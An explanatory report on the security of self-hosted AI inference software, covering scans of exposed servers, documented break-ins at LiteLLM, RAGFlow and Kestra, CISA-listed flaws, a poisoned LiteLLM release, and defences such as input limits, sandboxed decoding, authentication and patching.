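Wang and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, to find 353,211 addresses that appeared to run the software they were studying. When the team contacted these addresses, 63,243 responded. The team then requested each service's version number and compared it with vulnerability records. Of the services that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) had a version that matched at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Two of the paper's five authors work for the Chinese security company 360, which also took part in the 2017 study of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch.

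Three programs accounted for nearly 92% of the vulnerable services:

| Program | Main use | Services that responded | With a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 |
| Dify | building AI applications | 16,077 | 8,809 |
| Ollama | running models | 8,103 | 5,534 |

The researchers did not attack these services, so the last column is an estimate. An operator may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number, or turned off the feature that contains it. But the method cannot detect flaws that nobody has reported yet.

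Some services had several flaws, so the team counted each pairing of a service and a flaw, 133,411 in all. They judged that 50,370 of these (38%) could affect whether the service stayed available. That share is much larger than denial of service's share of the vulnerability records, partly because a few flaws in popular programs each affect thousands of servers. The 38% probably also includes flaws that let an attacker run code.

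*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate. Mysterium sells private internet connections, so it has an interest in making people worry about open ones. The count also does not show how many endpoints an attacker could damage. Some may have been public on purpose, and others may have checked users' identities in a way that the scan did not count.

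Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, scanned roughly 3,000 servers on the public internet running a single product, the LiteLLM gateway (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). Of these, 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no authentication, so close to 300 gateways were open to anyone. The other 90% had some protection, a much better result than Mysterium's 2% would suggest.

But requiring a secret key did not always protect a server. Wiz used the AI coding tool Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code and found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let a caller open a session with an invented key. Wiz confirmed that attackers could exploit it on hundreds of public servers. A second flaw, CVE-2026-59821, let a logged-in user run code with full rights.

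### Break-ins at AI gateways

Attackers have already used flaws like these. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) described three break-ins that their employer, Microsoft, investigated. Microsoft sells software for detecting such attacks, but their account is first-hand and includes evidence from the affected systems, such as records of the commands that ran on them.

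One victim was a LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway itself, probably by combining two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a user who had logged in run commands, and CVE-2026-48710, in the web framework Starlette, could let an attacker avoid the login. The attackers then did the following:

1. They copied passwords and keys from the running gateway, including keys for paid model services.
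2. They downloaded a program and disguised it as a normal part of Linux.
3. They removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners and prepared the machine to run their own.
4. They used a stolen database password to copy more keys, including those that the gateway had issued to its users.
5. They installed a login key so that they could return.

The mining software used the machine's main processor. A gateway only forwards requests, so the machine would usually have had no GPU to mine with. The stolen keys may have been worth more than the mining, since a criminal can use them to run expensive models at the victim's cost.

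The second victim ran RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions about an organisation's documents. The attackers changed the application so it sent them any new model-service keys users entered. Microsoft found no miner there and could not tell which flaw the attackers had used. The third victim ran Kestra, a program that automates sequences of tasks. Attackers apparently bypassed its login, created a task that ran their commands, and installed a miner.

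None of the flaws Microsoft named in the three cases is a memory error. The attackers did not need to defeat ASLR or arrange data on a heap, because they could misuse these programs' ways of running commands or changing files. Microsoft did not report that the attackers crashed a service or tampered with a model's answers.

Other security companies have seen similar activity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining in June on a customer's cloud machine that ran LiteLLM and had permission to use Amazon's hosted models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded attacks on LiteLLM and several other AI programs. Attacks on decoys show what attackers try, but not how many real organisations they have broken into.

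### The US list of exploited vulnerabilities

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that it knows attackers have used. A listing is stronger evidence of real attacks than a high CVSS score. LiteLLM appeared on the list at least three times in 2026.

The first clearly dated one of these entries, from May, is for CVE-2026-42208. LiteLLM inserted the caller's key directly into a database command, so a caller could send part of a command instead of a key. Attackers began using the flaw within days of its disclosure, according to *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026). *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*, a notice from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, covers the command-execution flaw that Microsoft linked to the gateway break-in.

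CISA added the third entry, for the invented-key flaw, on 2 September, a week before Wiz published its own description. The same update added seven flaws in total, including ones in Starlette and Kestra (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026). In August, CISA had added flaws in two other AI tools, Ray (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*, 2026) and MLflow (Paganini, *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, 2026).

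| Software | Use | Exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | passing requests to different models | database injection (CVE-2026-42208) |
| LiteLLM | the same | command execution (CVE-2026-42271) |
| LiteLLM | the same | accepts an invented key (CVE-2026-59822) |
| Starlette | handling web requests | faulty check of a request's host name (CVE-2026-48710) |
| Kestra | automating tasks | login bypass, probably CVE-2026-49869 |
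| Ray | spreading AI work across machines | code execution by way of a victim's web browser (CVE-2025-62593) |
| MLflow | managing machine-learning projects | makes the server send requests for the attacker (CVE-2026-64849) |

These seven flaws are not memory errors either. The Starlette entry is relevant to inference servers because vLLM is built on Starlette, as the news site Forkast points out, but it does not show that anyone has attacked vLLM through the flaw. Entries also don't indicate how many victims there were, and CISA can list only attacks that someone has noticed and reported.

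### A poisoned package

In October 2026 attackers reached far more machines without exploiting any bug in the software their victims were running. In May, LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but did not cancel the key. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code repositories and release a malicious version of LiteLLM.

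The malicious version was available for about two hours, and Wiz estimated that people and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times. It collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), traces the theft to Python startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts, so victims did not have to start LiteLLM itself. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

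The number of victims is probably well below 49,000, because one organisation's build system may download the same package many times. Even so, this incident probably affected more machines than any of the memory errors found in inference servers.

### Which outcomes have real attacks produced?

Of the three main outcomes (denial of service, wrong answers and code execution), only code execution has clearly occurred in real attacks on AI software. In the documented cases, the attackers injected commands, bypassed a login or distributed a malicious package. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker taking over an AI server by corrupting its memory. For example, Orca Security wrote that there were no publicly confirmed attacks using the vLLM video flaw, CVE-2026-22778. Its notice seems to date from soon after the flaw became public in February 2026, so it is weak evidence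 about the months since.

Deliberate crashes, memory exhaustion and corrupted models also appear to be known only from laboratories and researchers' test systems, as do the Rowhammer attacks on Nvidia cards and the demonstrations that used faulty GPU code. Cryptocurrency mining can slow a server down, but only as a side effect, and a miner earns nothing if the server stops.

The lack of reports is better evidence that attacks are rare when victims would probably notice them. Victims have a good chance of noticing stolen keys, which lead to unexpected bills, and cryptocurrency miners, which connect to known addresses. A server that runs out of memory may restart, and its operator may blame a bug or heavy traffic. Wrong answers from a model are even harder to trace to an attack.

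Criminals also have little reason to choose the harder methods. An exploit for a memory error may work only with one version of a library and one arrangement of memory, while a default key works on any server that accepts it. Crashing a chatbot brings in no money unless the attacker can demand payment to stop. A competitor or a government might have other motives, and would be less likely to leave a cryptocurrency miner for investigators to find.

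## What can operators and developers do about them?

Operators can limit the resources each request uses, restrict who can send requests, and reduce what a hijacked program can access. Developers choose which of these protections are on by default, and they leave many off. A few attacks need specific defenses: fairer queues for valid requests that fill the KV cache, SHELL for GPU code that accesses the host's memory, and ECC for Rowhammer.

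### Limits on decoded data

vLLM's security guide lists several size limits, all on by default:

| Input | Default limit | Attack it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | about 179 million pixels | a header that declares 4.29 billion pixels |
| Audio | 10 minutes, and 268 MB once decoded | a silent recording of 21 and a half hours |
| Embedding | 2.1 GB once expanded | a nearly empty sparse tensor that expands to 40 GB |
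| File fetched from a web address | 256 MB | a link to a file of many gigabytes |

Audio needs a limit on decoded bytes as well as on duration, because a program can calculate a recording's duration by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate in the file's header. If the header gives a rate 200 times too high, a recording of 21 and a half hours appears to last less than seven minutes, so it can pass the duration limit but still exceed the limit on decoded bytes.

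An earlier edition of vLLM's guide has no section on decoded media, so operators of older versions should not assume that these limits exist. The limits also exclude some legitimate users. The ten-minute audio limit is shorter than most meetings, so a transcription service would have to raise it. Setting it to zero turns the limit off.

A size limit on each item does not limit the total size of a request. In Hugging Face's *optimize multimodal deployments with vllm*, the default maximum is 999 pictures, 999 videos and 999 sound files per prompt. If a server decoded 999 pictures of the largest permitted size at once, they would take up 536 GB of memory. An application that needs only one picture per question can set the picture limit to one.

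vLLM also lets a caller ask for several answers to the same prompt, up to 16,384 by default. On the GPU that Wang and colleagues used for Fill and Squeeze, which had room for about 182,000 tokens, that many answers would fill the cache after 11 tokens each. The server would normally run only some of them at a time, but the rest would still need processing. For public services, the guide suggests a maximum of 64 or 128.

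Triton has a similar setting for models that send many responses to one request. It caps the number of response objects kept in memory for each queue, but the default is about 2.1 billion, which is no limit in practice. NVIDIA advises operators to lower the cap if strangers can use this feature, and warns that setting it too low slows the server.

Checking only for values that are too large misses other bad input. For example, a one-pixel picture crashed vLLM. Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* explains that llama.cpp's server accepted a negative value for a setting that should never be below zero. When the model's context filled up, the server used this value to calculate which tokens to remove, and wrote outside its memory. Rejecting negative values for that setting would have prevented the flaw, which received a severity score of 9.8.

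### Time limits, memory limits and spare copies

Developers cannot predict every input that will take too long or use too much memory, so a server also needs a way to stop work that has already started. This is easier if the work runs in a separate process, because the operating system can kill a process and recover all its memory. Stopping one thread inside a larger program may leave shared data half-changed.

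Suppose a server decodes media in eight worker processes, each with a limit of 4 GB and 30 seconds. A picture that needs 12.9 GB kills one worker but doesn't affect the engine or other users' answers. The drawbacks are that the workers can use up to 32 GB of host memory and can decode only eight files at a time. An attacker can still keep all eight workers busy by sending 16 slow files a minute, so the server also needs a limit for each customer.

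Spare copies of the server help if the attacker has to crash each one separately, but not if the load balancer resends the harmful request to every copy. Operators can set the load balancer to resend a request at most once, or not at all if the server crashed while processing it. Spare copies are probably the most expensive protection here, because each one needs its own GPUs.

### Who can reach the server

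Authentication prevents strangers from exploiting any flaw that requires a request, but it does not stop a paying customer or someone with a stolen key. vLLM's own API key also leaves `/invocations` and several control functions unprotected. Anyone who can reach the server can deny service without exploiting a bug, by calling `/pause` to stop it generating text or `/abort_requests` to cancel other people's requests.

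vLLM's guide therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives all outside requests and forwards only those for approved addresses. The proxy can also check identities and limit how often each customer sends requests. But it becomes another program to secure, and attackers have already broken into AI gateways that do this kind of work. A simple proxy with a short list of permitted addresses gives them less to exploit than a gateway with its own database and tools for running commands.

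A firewall should block outside access to all other ports. This protects the pickle-based messaging described earlier, llama.cpp's RPC server and PyTorch's tools for spreading work across machines. According to PyTorch's security policy, the PyTorch tools leave out authorisation for speed, so access has to be controlled at the network level.

Closed ports do not help if an attacker can make the server connect to an internal service. Many servers accept the web address of an image, and an attacker can supply an address inside the operator's network. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) points out that other software in the network cannot easily tell such a request from one that vLLM makes for its own purposes. vLLM can restrict downloads to approved sites, but the operator has to supply the list. By contrast, Intel's inference server refuses all web addresses for images until the operator approves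 some, according to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*.

### Decoding media in a separate process

If a decoder runs in the same process as the rest of the application, an overflow in the decoder can change any of the application's data. *FreePart* separates them. Ahad, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FreePart*, describe a tool that divides an application's library functions into four groups, for loading, processing, displaying and storing data. It then protects the application in three ways:

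1. Each group runs in its own process, and the application's own code runs in a fifth.
2. Each process may make only the system calls (requests to the operating system) that its functions need. OpenCV's loading functions needed 43.
3. When the application moves from one stage to the next, the data from the earlier stage becomes read-only.

One example is a program that marks multiple-choice exams from photos. A student submits a crafted picture that exploits OpenCV's image reader and changes the stored positions of the answer boxes, so the program reads everyone's answer B as answer A. FreePart keeps the positions in a separate process from the image reader, so the attack cannot reach them.

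The researchers tested 23 applications with attacks based on 18 real vulnerabilities, including several OpenCV flaws from 2017. FreePart contained all the attacks and slowed the applications by 3.68% on average. Much of the usual slowdown from separation comes from copying data between processes. FreePart often leaves data where it is until another process needs it, and without this the slowdown was 9.7%. Putting every library function in its own process would have been far worse, as that design copied 355 MB for one 1.7 MB exam photo.

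Separation limits an attack but does not prevent it. An attacker who takes over the loading process can still see other users' pictures in that process and pass false data to the next stage. Because an attacker may have altered a crashed process's variables, FreePart does not restore them, so the restarted process may not match the rest of the application. The tests used ordinary applications on one computer with a consumer graphics card. An inference server might slow down less, because decoding is a small part of its work, but Ahad and colleagues did not measure this.

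Browser developers have used the same idea for years. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* require complex formats such as images, audio and video to be parsed in a sandbox, a process with very few rights. The model can run outside the sandbox if it receives only simple data, such as an array of numbers. Splitting text into tokens does not count as complex parsing.

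Firefox can confine a library without giving it a separate process. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues describe RLBox in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*. It adds checks that keep a library's reads and writes inside the library's own part of memory. The browser must still check whatever the library returns. If a hijacked decoder returns a false picture size and the browser uses it unchecked, the overflow may happen in the browser's own code instead.

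### Restricting the server itself

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights it needs. An inference server normally doesn't need to run as root, change its own program files or start other programs. Triton's containers include an ordinary user account for running the server, but the operator has to select it. NVIDIA also warns that Triton does not sandbox models that contain code.

A system-call filter makes the operating system refuse actions that the server does not need. llamafile, which packages llama.cpp and a model as a single program, turns on such a filter by default when it runs as a server on Linux. According to *Security* in Mozilla.ai's llamafile guide, the server can then answer connections but cannot open new ones, write files or start programs. An attacker who hijacked it therefore could not easily download more tools or send stolen prompts to another machine.

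The machines that most need this protection lack it, because llamafile skips the filter whenever it uses a GPU. GPU drivers require direct access to the hardware, which the filter would block. According to the guide, "a GPU server is not sandboxed". Decoding media in a separate process avoids much of this problem, because ordinary decoding can run on the CPU under a strict filter while only the engine has access to the GPU.

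Operators may also weaken a container by copying an official example. The command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* runs vLLM as an ordinary user, which is good practice, but turns off the SELinux labels that Linux uses to keep a container's processes away from the host's files. Red Hat probably did this to avoid permission errors with the GPU or the shared model folder. Operators who can run the server with the labels on keep an extra barrier against container escape.

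Operators can also limit who has write access to vLLM's cache folder. vLLM stores compiled code and other data there and loads them without checking whether anyone has changed them. Some of the file formats can run code when loaded, so anyone who can write to the folder can take over the server the next time it reads a file there.

The attacks on vLLM and Triton showed that error messages should not contain memory addresses or the names of private memory regions. Without these details, users can no longer send support staff a useful description of the fault. The server can instead log the details and give the user a reference number, provided that outsiders cannot read the log.

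### What is on by default?

| Software | On by default | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | limits on media, embeddings and answers; development functions and run-time loading of adapters are off | authentication, reverse proxy, firewall, approved sites for downloads |
| Triton | models cannot change while the server runs | gateway, ordinary user account, limit on stored responses, turning off unused features |
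| llama.cpp | RPC server is off | sandbox for untrusted models and inputs, keeping the server off untrusted networks |
| PyTorch | weights-only loading, since version 2.6.0 | sandbox for untrusted models, private network for distributed work |
| llamafile | system-call filter on CPU servers | limits on which files it can read, any sandbox for GPU servers |
| OpenVINO's server | refuses web addresses for images | API key |

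The guides assume that someone else protects the network. NVIDIA, for example, describes Triton as one part of a larger system and expects a gateway to pass it only trusted, validated requests. That design is sensible for a company with a security team, but a researcher who rents a GPU and starts vLLM with one command gets a server without a login. Roboflow's *Securing a Self-Hosted Server* describes a safer default for its computer-vision server, which also requires no API key but which other machines normally cannot connect to.

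llama.cpp's security policy goes further and tells people not to use its web server on an untrusted network. Since a change in January 2026, the project also no longer counts denial-of-service bugs in that server as vulnerabilities. It asks people to report them as ordinary issues, so an operator who follows only security advisories may not hear about them.

### Why patches arrive late

A fix for a decoder has to pass through several projects before it reaches an inference server. After FFmpeg's developers fix a flaw, the maintainers of a Python package that bundles FFmpeg have to build and publish a new version. The server's developers may then have to allow that version, and the operator has to install it and restart the server.

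Copies of outside libraries inside other packages cause much of the delay. In *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular Python packages included such copies, but 28% of the packages in Python's public repository were affected through their dependencies. They also looked for CVE-2025-9951, the FFmpeg flaw used in the vLLM video attack. Of 53 packages that included the relevant library, 17 had a vulnerable copy in their latest version. In three of these, the package's Python code could reach the faulty function, and one had released a fix by the time of the study.

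Applications then fall behind the packages they use. The Python package `av` gives programs access to FFmpeg. Of the 364 packages that depended on it, 107 required a version with the flaw, and 57 of those could reach the faulty function. The researchers reported ten cases, none of which the maintainers had fixed. Their reports on other libraries had more success. Across ten flaws, maintainers fixed 54 of the 111 reported cases. All these counts measure possible exposure and don't prove that an attack would work.

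*PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) examined 378,573 Python packages and found 4,655 that explicitly required a version of a dependency with a known vulnerability. It also found 141,044 packages that permitted a vulnerable version, but this is less worrying because Python's installer normally chooses the newest version allowed.

Scanners often misreport flaws in copied libraries. A Linux distribution may fix a flaw in an old version without changing its main version number, so a scanner that checks only the number reports a flaw that is no longer there. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the copied code itself with a database of Linux packages. For one flaw in the download library curl, 37 of 67 copies looked vulnerable by version number, but only eight were. In a wider test, at most a third of the warnings from four existing tools were correct.

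Lists of a package's contents would help, but they are incomplete. Since September 2025, a common tool for building Python packages has been able to record the libraries it copies from a Linux distribution. It omits libraries that the maintainers compiled themselves, including 51 of the 53 copies of FFmpeg.

Linux distributions can also be slow. Red Hat's report of the FFmpeg flaw for EPEL 9, a collection of extra packages for its Linux system, dates from September 2025 (Suckevicz (2025), in *CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg*) and was still open in May 2026. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* listed three releases as vulnerable in February 2026, although two of them had FFmpeg versions that Alexopoulos and colleagues count as repaired. Debian's list may therefore have been out of date, which would be another problem for operators who rely on it.

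Some flaws have no official patch. When Cyera published ten flaws in llama.cpp, five had no fix, so Cyera released its own patches. An official fix would still have to reach Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller programs that include llama.cpp. According to PyTorch's documentation, TorchServe, an older inference server, will receive no more security patches, so its users need to move to another server.

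The last delay comes from operators, who have to test each new version with their models before upgrading. vLLM went from version 0.14 to 0.30 between about February and September 2026, roughly one new version every two weeks. Upgrading also requires a restart, which loses unfinished answers and can leave expensive GPUs idle for minutes. Operators who run two copies of the server can stop sending requests to one, let it finish its answers, and upgrade it while the other keeps working. While waiting for a patch, operators can turn off the affected feature. For example, servers that did not run a video model were safe from the vLLM video attack.

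### Decoders in memory-safe languages

Patching removes one overflow at a time, while a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents nearly all of them by checking that each access stays inside its buffer. If an access would go outside, the program stops or returns an error. Python has similar checks, but they don't protect vLLM from a faulty decoder in OpenCV or FFmpeg, because those libraries are written largely in C and C++.

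Rewriting all of FFmpeg would be an enormous job. Replacing only the decoders that a server exposes is more realistic, though a new decoder may be slower or reject unusual files that the old one accepted. Developers can also use FFmpeg's build settings to leave out formats. Leaving out the JPEG 2000 decoder would have stopped the vLLM video attack, and few users need that format.

Memory safety does not prevent memory exhaustion. A Rust program can reserve 12.9 GB because of the picture size given in a file's header without violating memory safety.

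### Three attacks compared

The table shows how each measure applies to an image with a declared size of 4.29 billion pixels, a video that overflows a buffer in the software decoding it, and a pickled model that contains a hidden command.

| Measure | Oversized picture | Decoder overflow | Malicious model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on decoded size | stops it | does nothing | does nothing |
| Spare copies of the server | limits the damage | limits a crash, but not a takeover | does nothing |
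| Authentication on every route | stops strangers, but not customers | stops strangers, but not customers | does nothing |
| Firewall on internal ports | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| Block on outgoing connections | does nothing | limits the damage | limits the damage |
| Decoding in a restricted process with a memory limit | limits the damage | limits the damage | does nothing |
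| Ordinary user account and system-call filter for the server | does nothing | limits the damage | limits the damage |
| Error messages without addresses | does nothing | makes a takeover harder | does nothing |
| Patched decoder | does nothing | stops it, if the flaw is known | does nothing |
| Memory-safe decoder | does nothing | reduces it to an error or a crash | does nothing |
| Safetensors instead of pickle | does nothing | does nothing | stops it |

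The firewall row shows only that these three attacks do not use internal ports. For a flaw such as LMCache's, a firewall would be the most effective measure until a patch was released.

A malicious model file gets past most of the measures because the operator loads it deliberately, so it bypasses the checks on requests. The command hidden in the file runs during loading, so a system-call filter must be on before the server loads the model. An operator who must use a pickled model can load it once in an isolated container without network access, save the weights as safetensors, and give only the new file to the server.
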